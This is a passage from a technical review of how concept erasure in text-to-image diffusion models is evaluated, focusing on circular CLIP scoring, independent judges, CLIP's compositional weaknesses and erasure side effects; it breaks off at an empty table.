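If those related prompts are ignored, the loss is smallest when u points along αa − t. Yin and colleagues set α to 1.2. If, for illustration, the cosine between a and t is 0.8, the edited vector has a cosine of about −0.06 with the target (an angle of 93 degrees) and 0.55 with its old position. The loss defines this shift entirely in the original CLIP's space. Scores computed with the edited encoder would reflect the shift whether or not the images had changed.

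### Which models judged the images

Papers on these methods mostly leave the verdict on erasure to models other than CLIP.

| Method and test | Judge of whether the target is gone | CLIP model behind any image scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchi and Takagi's few-shot method | CLIP score | Not named in their account of the scoring |
| CLIPErase | YOLOv5, an object detector | None in the test of generated images |
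| DiffQuickFix and HiRM, compared in 2026 | A classifier for styles and objects, NudeNet, and InternVL2.5-8B | Not named |
| AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, compared by Yin and colleagues | NudeNet, a painting classifier and ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |

After the CLIPErase edit, the share of images in which a pretrained YOLOv5 detected an apple fell from 100 to 2 percent. This is the most striking result for CLIPErase, and it isn't circular because YOLOv5 uses neither of CLIP's encoders. Detection also fell from 90 to 8 percent for bicycles, from 84 to 6 percent for chairs and from 88 to 6 percent for elephants. Yang and colleagues took 50 captions per object from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and many of the captions mention other things that the model should still draw.

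The numbers are less precise than they look. All eight percentages are even, which would fit 50 images per object. If so, the remaining 2 percent for apples is a single image, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 11 percent. The measurement could also be wrong for reasons other than circularity. Yang and colleagues didn't report how often YOLOv5 misses a distorted apple, and the results in EMMA showed how much a detector's accuracy can drop after erasure.

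For the paper that introduced DiffQuickFix, Fuchi and Takagi's list of published measures gives only the CLIP score and doesn't name the checkpoint (the set of trained weights). The score could therefore come from an untouched ViT-L/14 or from a different CLIP. A later comparison with HiRM is easier to interpret because it used a Vision Transformer trained to recognise the styles and objects in UnlearnCanvas. This classifier failed to find the target in 96.4 percent of DiffQuickFix's images for styles and 94.0 percent for objects, compared with 96.2 percent in both categories for HiRM-S. The researchers didn't use CLIP for these classifications, but they did use it to check ordinary prompts and to score some attacks.

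Yin and colleagues report using CLIP ViT-B/32 to measure how well the altered generator follows COCO captions, and classifiers to measure erasure. Averaged over ordinary prompts and three kinds of attack, the painting classifier recognised Van Gogh in 1.5 percent of AdvUnlearn's images and none of S-GRACE's. ResNet-50 detected a parachute in 12.5 percent of AdvUnlearn's images and 1.0 percent of S-GRACE's. These results are evidence that text-encoder methods can succeed, and they don't depend on CLIP scores.

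Their tests of violence and illegal activity are a partial exception. These used Q16, a detector of inappropriate images built on CLIP. S-GRACE's average rate for violence was 22.5 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for unaltered Stable Diffusion. The drop may be entirely real, but the detector used to measure it is related to the network that S-GRACE edited.

### The case for and against an untouched copy

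Many testers would naturally score the images with the original ViT-L/14, since it is the default in Lightning AI's software.

Scoring with an unedited CLIP provides a fixed standard. The scorer's vectors for the word "apple" and for any given picture do not change, so a clear apple from the altered generator will score as high as any other clear apple. A fall in the average score therefore means that the pictures have changed.

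The objection is about how the images change. The U-Net was trained to generate images from this encoder's output, so editing the encoder mainly affects the features that its output controls. The original scorer may give those same features a lot of weight. In an invented example, ViT-L/14 links "Grumpy Cat" mostly to a downturned mouth, while people also know the cat by its flat face and the colour of its fur. An edit that removes only the mouth could lower the score sharply, even though people would still recognise the cat. A scorer that weights these features differently might be less prone to this error.

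Methods that edit only the U-Net share this weakness to some degree, since ViT-L/14 also encodes their prompts. The concern is stronger for a method like S-GRACE, because its loss contains the cosine with the target's original text vector, which is one of the two vectors that the CLIP score compares.

Two details loosen the connection. While the U-Net reads a vector for each of the 77 token positions, the CLIP score takes only the one at the end of the text, multiplies it by a projection matrix P and scales it to length one:

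c = P · h_end / ‖P · h_end‖

An edit could change the vectors for "Van" and "Gogh" a great deal and the one at the end very little, or the reverse. The text encoder also affects the finished picture only through the U-Net, which nobody trained to lower a CLIP score.

The methods tend to change both kinds of output. HiRM's loss averages over all token positions, including the special ones at the start and end. CLIPErase trains on the single projected vector, but the other positions pass through the same layers, and the YOLOv5 results show that the training affected the generated images.

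A change in a prompt's text vector doesn't always change the images, so it is not by itself evidence about them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, added "Please forget anything about" the target to prompts for ten concepts, without editing any network. The cosine similarity between the text vectors of the prompt and the concept's name fell by 0.045 on average, but the similarity between the resulting images and the name, measured with a separate CLIP model, fell by only 0.0006. Sample images still showed Van Gogh and his style.

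Yin and colleagues have a result that is relevant to the objection, though they collected it for another purpose. They took models from which ESD had partly removed Van Gogh's style, nudity or churches, and compared ways of searching for inputs that bring the removed target back. One search added a term to keep the input close to the target's name in the text space of Stable Diffusion's encoder. They used ViT-B/32 to score the images against both a description of the target and images from their most thorough search.

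| Search | CLIP score for the target | Similarity to images from the most thorough search |
|---|---|---|
| One noise sample | 23.79 | 0.606 |
| One noise sample with text guidance | 24.73 | 0.614 |
| A new noise sample at each step | 24.97 | 0.644 |

Text guidance closed 80 percent of the gap between the two unguided searches when measured by the score against text, but only 20 percent when measured by similarity to images. Steering the input in one CLIP model's text space therefore raised another CLIP model's text score more than expected from the images' resemblance to the reference set. If the same is true of edits that push a concept away, switching to a different CLIP model would still leave some of the bias. The evidence is thin because it covers three concepts and comes from a search that was trying to restore them. An image can also show a church without resembling the reference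 churches.

### Choosing a scorer from outside the generator

Fuchi and Takagi tried to rule out this dependence in EraseEval. They were testing Stable Diffusion 1.4, which contains the ViT-L/14 text encoder, so they excluded that encoder and evaluated only with models that are not part of the generator.

Their direct test of the target clearly follows the rule. It uses GPT-4o, PaliGemma as the detection model, and ModernBERT, which was trained only on text, as the text encoder. The tests on unrelated prompts follow the rule less clearly. The models listed for them are EVA02 CLIP as the text encoder and, as the image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px, a version of the excluded model that takes larger images.

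The pairing is odd, because vectors from two separately trained CLIP models have unrelated coordinates, so a cosine between them would be meaningless. The original generator's score of 0.279 looks like it came from a matched pair. Perhaps the OpenAI encoder was used only for CMMD, which compares two sets of pictures using CLIP's image vectors and needs no text. Either way, the evaluation technically follows the rule, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains no CLIP image encoder. But it serves the rule's purpose less well, because OpenAI built both versions to the same design and they probably share most of their blind spots.

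It matters little for EraseEval's own results, because its 11 methods work on the U-Net or on adapters attached to it. Fuchi and Takagi left out AdvUnlearn because of its running time, and they also left out their own text-encoder method. The rule is a good one, but they did not apply it to text-encoder erasure, where it is most needed.

A tester who wants a scorer independent of CLIP has to check its components, because some models with other names contain CLIP. Q16 does, and so does ShareGPT4V, the captioner that did worst on altered images in EMMA. ShareGPT4V encodes images with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels.

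For everyday objects, a detector such as YOLOv5 is the simplest remedy. For targets outside its categories, the tester can combine a CLIP model that another developer trained on different data with human labels for a sample of the images. Agreement between two CLIP models is weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and people, because the models may have learned the same shortcuts from similar captions.

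### A test that would measure the bias

A tester can measure the size of the bias by comparing images from three generators: the original, one with an edited text encoder and one with an edited U-Net. All three get the same prompts and starting noise. The tester scores every image with an edited ViT-L/14, the original ViT-L/14 and an unrelated CLIP model, and people label the images without knowing which generator made them.

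CLIP models have different scales, so each scorer needs its own cut-off for the target, except the edited one. The edited scorer should keep the original's cut-off so that the comparison shows the effect of the edit.

The following figures are invented. They give the share of images in which each scorer detects an apple, assuming no false positives.

| Images from | People | Edited ViT-L/14 | Original ViT-L/14 | Unrelated CLIP |
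|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 95% | 0% | 93% | 93% |
| Generator with an edited text encoder | 20% | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| Generator with an edited U-Net | 20% | 0% | 16% | 16% |

The edited scorer detects no apples even in the original generator's images, nearly all of which show one. This result shows that using the edited scorer to test whether the generator has lost the concept is circular.

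On the original generator's images, the original ViT-L/14 and the unrelated CLIP do equally well. On images from the generator with an edited text encoder, the original ViT-L/14 misses 11 of every 20 apples, while the unrelated CLIP misses 4. The U-Net edit serves as a control, because the original ViT-L/14 might simply be worse at recognising damaged apples of any kind. Let m be the share of visible apples that a scorer misses. The bias is then

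B = [m_original − m_unrelated]_text edit − [m_original − m_unrelated]_U-Net edit

In this example, B is (55 − 20) − (20 − 20), or 35 percentage points. A value near zero would show no sign of the suspected bias in the untouched copy for that method and concept. With 500 images from each altered generator, about 100 would show an apple, so the standard error of a single miss rate would be up to five points.

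Yang and colleagues ran two parts of such an experiment. They measured the circular effect by giving the same photographs to the original and the edited CLIP, and they gave images from both generators to an unrelated detector. They didn't report scores from an untouched CLIP for the generated images, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have been biased.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* provides another partial comparison in its tests of HiRM-S. The researchers tried to bring back ten objects and three artists' styles by adding noise to the latent during generation. They reported a CLIP score for the target and the share of images that an ImageNet classifier assigned to the target object.

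| Method | CLIP score for the target | Classified as the target object |
|---|---|---|
| HiRM-S | 24.6 | 7.0% |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.1 | 2.7% |
| Task vectors | 26.5 | 11.0% |

HiRM-S ties with STEREO and beats gradient ascent on CLIP score. However, the classifier detected the object more often in HiRM-S's images than in images from either of the other two methods. A CLIP score biased in favor of methods that edit the text encoder would produce this pattern.

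Several other things would also explain the disagreement between the CLIP score and the classifier. The CLIP average includes the three styles, which the ImageNet classifier can't detect. The figures for the other methods come from earlier tests by Lu and colleagues, and the comparison doesn't name the CLIP checkpoint, so the scores may come from different checkpoints. In a second attack, where the altered model completed pictures that the original had begun, the two measures no longer disagreed. HiRM-S had a higher CLIP score than the other three methods, at 25.8, and only task vectors, gradient ascent and STEREO had classification rates below its 9.4 percent. The crossed test would settle what these two results leave open.

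### Generators with other text encoders

Newer generators rely less on CLIP to encode the prompt. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3 as combining OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a larger OpenCLIP model and T5, a language model trained only on text. Flux, another widely used generator, uses both T5 and CLIP.

Flux also uses a second text encoder, T5, so editing CLIP's encoder changes only one of the routes from the prompt to the picture. HiRM's edited encoder can be put into Flux without further training, but it removes less there on Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to recover nudity from altered models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM-R reduced the share of images flagged by NudeNet from 95.8 percent to zero on one version of the test. In Flux, the same kind of edit reduced the rate only from 88.4 to 37.9 percent, probably because T5 still carried much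 of the request. Altering Flux's image network with ESD alone gave a rate of 41.1 percent, and adding HiRM-R lowered it to 12.6 percent.

Editing T5 would not make the CLIP score circular, because T5 has no image encoder and is not used to compute the score. A CLIP scorer is also more independent of a generator that encodes prompts only with T5 than of Stable Diffusion 1.x, though the score's other weaknesses remain.

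T5 makes some erasure methods harder to apply. Fan and colleagues searched for the words whose T5 vectors were closest to that of "nude" and found "lean", "deer" and "girl". Methods that use distances between single words to choose an anchor, or to decide which concepts need protection, can't rely on such neighbours. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the concepts to preserve, and trained adapters in the image network without changing the text encoder.

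The same dependence can arise with generators that read prompts through a vision-language model. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL as its text encoder, and George and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to judge erasure. If someone removed a concept by editing that encoder and then used the edited model to judge whether the images showed the concept, the test would be as circular as one with an edited CLIP. An unedited Qwen2.5-VL would raise the same doubts as an unedited ViT-L/14 does for Stable Diffusion. The crossed test would work here too, with people and an unrelated judge in the other columns.

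## Controlled tests of composition and fine detail

Scoring with an unrelated CLIP model avoids circularity, but the score can still overlook details that all CLIP models tend to miss. Researchers have looked for such details by changing one thing in a caption or an image and checking whether CLIP still prefers the right match. Most of the best-known results date from 2022 to 2024, and they remain relevant because erasure studies still use the same networks, especially OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

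### The same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one item, one photograph shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants, and the other shows plants surrounding a lightbulb.

An item counts towards the text score if CLIP scores the right caption higher than the wrong one for both photographs. It counts towards the image score if CLIP scores the right photograph higher than the wrong one for both captions, and towards the group score if it meets both conditions.

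| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The image score is the closest to an erasure test, because testers also hold the text fixed and compare images. With vectors of length one, an item passes only if

(v₀ − v₁) · t₀ > 0 and (v₀ − v₁) · t₁ < 0

where v₀ and v₁ are the photographs and t₀ and t₁ their captions. If the two captions have nearly the same vector, the two products usually have the same sign. CLIP then prefers the same photograph for both captions and fails the item. A scorer that largely ignores word order should therefore do worse than guessing, as CLIP did. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, CLIP's image score was zero.

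Some Winoground items are hard for other reasons. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), an earlier analysis found that 19.5 percent of them require complex reasoning and 12.5 percent have unusual wording. But on 26 items whose paired captions often differ in the words themselves, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", CLIP's text score was 81 percent, slightly above people's 77 percent. This suggests that CLIP responds more to the words than to their arrangement.

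*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test, ARO. In 23,937 cases, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one that reversed the relation, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another 28,748, the wrong caption swapped two properties, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 63 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second, while guessing would give 50 percent. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cropped the photographs closely around objects that took up a good part of the picture, so small objects don't explain the errors.

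### Wrong captions that sound right

Some wrong captions, such as one about grass eating a horse, are easy to reject without looking at the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was a serious problem in earlier tests. Captions from those tests were given to two models that never saw the images, one that judged whether a sentence was plausible and one that judged whether it was grammatical. On nine of ten tasks, these text-only models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

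For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write sensible but wrong captions for COCO photographs, and people removed any that were true. The researchers then balanced the remaining 7,512 examples so that the right caption was no more likely than the wrong one to sound plausible or grammatical. The accuracy of the two text-only models fell to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The table shows how often two CLIP models and people chose the right caption.

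| Change in the wrong caption | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-bigG/14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another object | 94.1% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Another attribute | 79.2% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Another relation | 65.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Two objects swapped | 60.2% | 62.2% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 62.3% | 74.9% | 100% |
| An object added | 78.3% | 92.2% | 99% |
| An attribute added | 71.5% | 84.5% | 99% |

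Both models are good at detecting a different object but poor at detecting that two objects have swapped places. When the wrong caption added an object, such as a trash can next to a red fire hydrant, ViT-L/14 scored that caption higher than the correct one in 22 percent of cases. An image could therefore score high against a whole prompt even when it lacks one of the things in the prompt.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on scrambled captions, which raised its accuracy on ARO's relation tests from 63 to 81 percent. The resulting model, NegCLIP, gained less on SugarCrepe. When the wrong captions swapped two elements, NegCLIP scored 75.3 percent, compared with 63.3 for the original ViT-B/32 and 70.8 for a version fine-tuned on ordinary COCO captions. Much of NegCLIP's apparent progress on the older tests probably came from learning to recognize scrambled wording.

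### Different pictures with similar vectors

Captions can't reveal every visual detail that CLIP misses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for images that look different to people but have similar CLIP vectors. The researchers kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. They used 150 of these pairs to build the MMVP test, with questions such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly.

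Two images can have CLIP embeddings with a high cosine that still preserve the difference between them. When two vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.95, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32. Their scores for the same text could differ by up to that much, which is more than the usual range of CLIP scores. But if the text vector points in a random direction among ViT-L/14's 768 dimensions, the typical difference is only about 0.01. How well CLIP scores separate the images therefore depends on how closely the text vector lines up with the difference between their embeddings.

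A second version of the test, MMVP-VLM, checks this directly with 15 pairs of images for each of nine visual patterns. A model passes a pair only if it matches both images to the right short descriptions. Guessing independently for each image would pass 25 percent of pairs on average.

| Pattern | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | Best of ten CLIP-type models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
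| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Written text | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Average of all nine patterns | 19.3% | 39.3% |

The row for specific features is the most relevant to characters and logos, which people often recognise by one or two details. ViT-L/14 passed two of the 15 pairs in that row, and the best models passed four. Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two of the nine patterns, colour and state.

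These percentages overstate how often CLIP fails on ordinary images, because the researchers selected pairs with similar ViT-L/14 embeddings. The selection also biases the comparison against that model. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

### Captions about what is missing

"A photo without a dog" is an unsafe choice of second candidate text to compare with "a photo of a dog", though it looks like the natural one. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) shows why with NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice task, a model has to choose the one true description of an image from four. The right answer may name an object in the image, say that an object is missing, or do both.

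*Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 by type of answer. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| The right answer | Images from COCO | Images from VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Names what is there | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Names what is there and what is missing | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Only names what is missing | 6.8% | 3.3% |

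If CLIP ignores the word "not", it gives higher scores to captions that mention objects in the picture. For a picture of a dog without a cat, it then scores "this image does not include a dog" above "this image does not include a cat". This explains why the last row is so far below chance.

Alhamoud and colleagues found that neither larger CLIP models nor two more recent alternatives, SigLIP and AIMV2, handled negation any better. In Pokhrel and colleagues' 2026 tests, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B scored 24.8 percent on the COCO questions and 27.6 percent on the VOC2007 ones. Their method, NAES, raised these figures to 82.4 and 93.0 percent without retraining CLIP. For a caption that says "no chair", NAES scores the image against "chair" and converts a high score into a low one, so CLIP doesn't have to interpret the negation.

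If "without" changes every image's score by about the same amount, an erasure test that relies on the word can give the same result whatever the images show. If it raises every score by 0.01, "a photo without a dog" always gets the higher score, and the original generator passes even if all its images show dogs. If it lowers every score by 0.01, the generator fails even when it draws no dogs. Testing the original generator's images would reveal the first problem but not the second, so the tester also needs images without dogs.

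Models that answer questions about images have difficulty with negation too. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that they did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. A tester who uses such a model as a judge should ask "Is there a dog?" and count the "no" answers, instead of asking whether the dog is missing.

### Why CLIP misses these differences

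One cause is the training task, which only requires the model to score the right caption above the others in its batch. For an image of a horse eating grass, the other captions may describe kitchens, trains and beaches, but almost never grass eating a horse, so recognising "horse" and "grass" is enough to pick the right one. A model can therefore reach a low loss while treating each caption as a bag of words, ignoring their order.

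Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in captions and had models match the captions with images from COCO and Flickr30k. Most models lost little accuracy. Cutting the images into nine patches and rearranging them also had little effect on accuracy. These results show that the matching task doesn't require information about arrangement, though they don't prove that the task is the only reason CLIP lacks that information.

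The second cause is that CLIP reduces a whole image to one vector, which represents a small object together with everything else in the picture. Suppose, as a simplification, that an image's score for "Grumpy Cat" is an average over its area, with 0.28 for the cat and 0.15 for the rest. A cat that fills 60 percent of the picture would give a score of 0.228, but one that fills 5 percent would give 0.157, barely above the background. CLIP does not average by area, since its attention layers can give a small region more weight.

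Abbasi and colleagues (2025) found a bias of this kind in controlled experiments with several objects. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, summarise the finding as CLIP's image encoder favouring larger objects and its text encoder favouring the object named first in a description. The second bias is a reason to score images against the target's name alone, since "a street with Grumpy Cat" and "Grumpy Cat on a street" may produce different scores.

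Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is partly geometric because no single space compared by cosine can represent attribute binding (which attribute belongs to which object), spatial relations and negation together. They assume that each image and each text gets one vector and that the score depends only on the angle between them, so their argument does not cover scorers that use several vectors per image or combine several scores.

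A simplified model shows how binding can conflict with ordinary matching. It adds assumptions of its own. An image and its correct description get the same vector, and a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. The vector for "red cube" is

red + cube + r

where "red" and "cube" have length one and r, of length ρ, represents this particular combination. All the components are at right angles to one another. Now compare a red cube and a blue ball with a blue cube and a red ball. The cosine between the two scenes is

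4 / (4 + 2ρ²)

Raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowers the cosine between the scenes from 1, where the scorer cannot distinguish them, to 0.67, where it can. The same change also lowers the cosine between a red cube and the plain word "cube", 1 / √(2 + ρ²), from 0.71 to 0.58. Representing combinations more clearly therefore weakens the match with simple names that most erasure tests depend on.

Negation creates a different conflict. A picture of an empty beach fits "no dog", "no cat" and "no truck", so all three texts should be close to it. A picture of a dog should be close to "no cat" and "no truck" but far from "no dog". Each negated text therefore has to match nearly every image, rather than the few that an object's name has to match.

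These examples show tensions but don't prove that a correct representation is impossible, and any such proof depends on how strictly it defines "correct". Some of the weakness comes from training, since LAION's ViT-bigG/14 handles swapped attributes much better than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Pokhrel and colleagues' results fit the geometric argument in one respect. They got far better answers from unchanged CLIP encoders by combining several cosines, so the vectors contained useful information that a single cosine did not use.

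### Objects and attributes after erasure

Erasure studies have rarely tested such cases. According to *Mosaic* (2026), they typically assume that each image contains only one target concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt from each altered model.

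Erasing a general concept had little effect on the specific kinds of thing it covers. After "vehicle" was erased, CLIP still recognised a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of the images generated from prompts for cars and other kinds of vehicle, depending on the method. A test that used only the word "vehicle" would not have shown this.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether an erased object's attributes move to another object. For the target "couch", a prompt might ask for a blue couch and a potted plant, and they checked the image for a blue couch and for a blue plant. The table compares CLIP's zero-shot results with those of Qwen2.5-VL. RECE, like UCE, calculates its edit directly.

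| Model | Target with its attribute, CLIP | Target with its attribute, Qwen | Other object with that attribute, CLIP | Other object with that attribute, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.2% | 91.2% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| UCE | 31.6% | 29.6% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| RECE | 24.4% | 24.8% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| SPM | 33.0% | 34.5% | 61.1% | 62.3% |

CLIP's results on SugarCrepe give reason to doubt the numbers for the other object. A scorer that detects only "blue" and "plant" would find a blue plant whenever a blue couch stood next to a green plant. This may explain part of the 35 percent before erasure. But erasure removes most of the couches, which should make such errors rarer, yet the rate rises. Real leakage more likely explains most of the increase, although a blue wall or floor could also cause false matches.

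The agreement between CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL is good evidence for CLIP's averages on common objects. Two other question-answering models, BLIP and Florence-2, also gave average rates within three points of CLIP's. But models with equal averages can still disagree about individual images. If two models each detect the target in 30 percent of images, they could agree on every image or disagree on as many as 60 percent of them.

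Erasing a concept can also damage composition in unrelated images. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) used 16 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the models on harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They measured damage to the generator, not CLIP's accuracy, but their results show that an average CLIP score reflects little of that damage.

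| Model | CLIP score on neutral prompts | Score for drawing two objects | Score for spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.247 | 0.351 | 0.117 |
| SPM | 0.243 | 0.323 | 0.125 |
| UCE | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.092 |
| MACE | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.056 |

UCE's CLIP score fell by 2 percent, while its score for drawing two objects fell by 24 percent. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the prompts differ and even an unrelated image has a CLIP score of about 0.15, by the earlier estimate. Measured from that baseline, UCE's CLIP score fell by about 6 percent, still much less than its score for drawing two objects.

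An altered generator may omit an object or give it the wrong colour more often than the original did, and CLIP is poor at detecting some of these changes. Most conclusions about how this affects erasure tests are inferred from unaltered images.

| Case | Likely error | Tested on erased models? |
|---|---|---|
| A small Grumpy Cat remains in the background | False absence, because larger objects dominate the image vector | No, inferred from the size bias |
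| A logo without words remains on a shoe | False absence, because the logo is small and depends on fine detail | No, inferred from the size bias and MMVP |
| One erased character stands among similar ones | Either error, because a few features distinguish them | No, inferred from MMVP |
| The erased object's colour moves to another object | False presence of the original combination | Partly: SEE measured the movement, but not CLIP's errors against human labels |
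| "A photo without a dog" is the opposing text | Either error, because CLIP largely ignores "without" | No, inferred from NegBench |

A logo that contains a brand name may behave differently, because written words can sway CLIP strongly. For combinations such as "kids with guns", separate scores for children and guns, like those of Kumari and colleagues, show whether each is present but not who is holding the gun. Scoring the whole phrase would not show this either if CLIP responds mainly to the two nouns.

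### Style in paintings

Artistic style is a common target for erasure, and it isn't confined to one part of the picture. Asperti and colleagues tested CLIP on 1,521 paintings and drawings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. They matched the images with short summaries of their content, and separately with texts of the form "an artwork in [style] style".

| CLIP model | Right summary ranked first | Right style ranked first | Right style in the top five |
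|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 67.8% | 31.6% | 73.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.4% | 40.0% | 79.5% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 81.4% | 45.7% | 83.1% |

CLIP did much better with the summaries, even though there were far more summaries than styles. The summaries also mention the subject, which gives CLIP more information. In many of its style errors, CLIP confused closely related styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism or Baroque and Rococo. It also labeled many Baroque, Romantic and Realist works "Academic".

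This suggests that in an erasure study, CLIP may fail to detect that a generator has replaced one style with a similar one. If the candidate list includes closely related styles, CLIP may also misclassify an intact style, making it appear erased. The evidence is indirect, because Asperti and colleagues tested the names of movements. CLIP may recognise "Van Gogh" more reliably than "Post-Impressionism", since captions on the web often name the painter. Before relying on CLIP for a particular artist, a tester can test it on genuine works by that artist and by close contemporaries.

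### When a coarse score is enough

Defenders of CLIP can reasonably reply that most erasure tests don't require a scorer to judge composition. A scorer doesn't have to identify what stands to the left of the Eiffel Tower, or which object is red, to detect whether the tower fills the frame. Winoground and ARO hold the objects constant and change their arrangement, while a simple erasure test compares images with and without the object.

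SugarCrepe and SEE both support this reply. In SugarCrepe, ViT-L/14 picked the correct caption 94 percent of the time when the wrong one named a different object, far more often than when the wrong one swapped objects. In SEE's tests of altered models, CLIP's average results for common objects matched those of three other models.

But the 94 percent applies to easy comparisons, because Hsieh and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to choose replacements that made the new scene as different as possible from the original. Those replacements resemble swapping a church for a garbage truck. Erasure with an anchor concept often deliberately makes a smaller change, such as replacing Grumpy Cat with another cat.

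The reply also depends on a failed erasure leaving a large, clear object. Partial erasure can leave a small or distorted one, and in EMMA, CLIP's agreement with people fell sharply on altered images. A coarse score is therefore best suited to detecting obvious failures. If an altered generator still draws clear, centred Eiffel Towers, CLIP will probably detect them, but a low score is weaker evidence that no tower remains in the picture.

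### Scoring parts of an image

Cropping makes small objects fill more of CLIP's input. When an image of 512 by 512 pixels is resized to CLIP's usual 224 pixels, a logo 40 pixels wide shrinks to about 18 pixels, slightly wider than one patch in ViT-L/14. If the tester first cuts the image into a three-by-three grid and enlarges the section with the logo to 224 pixels, the logo is about 52 pixels wide and covers the area of about 14 patches.

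Pokhrel and colleagues use crops in this way. They score the whole image and every section of a two-by-two and a three-by-three grid, 14 views in all. For each object they keep the strongest response:

e = maxᵣ [ cos(vᵣ, c_object) − medianₖ cos(vᵣ, cₖ) ]

Here vᵣ is the vector for view r, and k runs over a list of object categories. Subtracting the median corrects for views that score high against every category. Rescaling the result makes it comparable with CLIP's other scores.

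For erasure, this approach directly addresses the leftover cat in the background, but it has not yet been tested on erased models. NAES's large gains on NegBench can't be credited to the crops alone, because they also come partly from splitting captions and comparing the answer options. Pokhrel and colleagues say they aim to rank descriptions correctly, not to give calibrated probabilities that an object is absent.

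Taking the maximum of 14 scores creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If each view had a 2 percent chance of one and the errors were independent, the chance for the whole image would be

1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 25%

The views overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a cut-off chosen for whole images would still be too lenient. To keep the rate at 2 percent per image under the same assumptions, each view would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.14 percent. The tester should set the cut-off using the maximum score from images that people have confirmed don't contain the target.

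A grid can also cut an object in two, or remove the surroundings that make it recognisable. A section full of brown fur could be part of Grumpy Cat, another cat or a rug. Overlapping crops reduce the first problem, and including the whole image as one of the views reduces the second. Neither restores the detail that CLIP misses in MMVP's pairs, where the object is often already large. High-scoring crops do still show human labellers where to look.

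## Images optimised or altered to mislead CLIP

CLIP makes mistakes on ordinary photographs in the tests of composition and fine detail. Searching for mistakes, by adjusting an image until its CLIP score rises or falls, reveals much larger ones. This matters for erasure because some methods use CLIP during training, and that training is also a search for images with a particular score.

### Steering a generator with CLIP

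An early warning came from GLIDE, for which Nichol and colleagues compared two ways of making a generator follow its prompt. The first was classifier-free guidance, which Stable Diffusion also uses. The second, CLIP guidance, consults a CLIP model at every denoising step and shifts the image towards a better match with the caption. The shifted prediction is

μ + s · Σ · ∇( f(x_t) · g(c) )

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the generator's own prediction for the next, less noisy image. The dot product compares CLIP's vectors for the current image and the caption, its gradient ∇ is the change to the image that improves the match fastest, and s sets the strength.

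On COCO captions, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting errors in the scoring model, so they showed people pairs of images and asked either which one fitted a caption better or which one looked more like a photograph. They collected 1,000 comparisons for each question and converted them into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

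| Guidance | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
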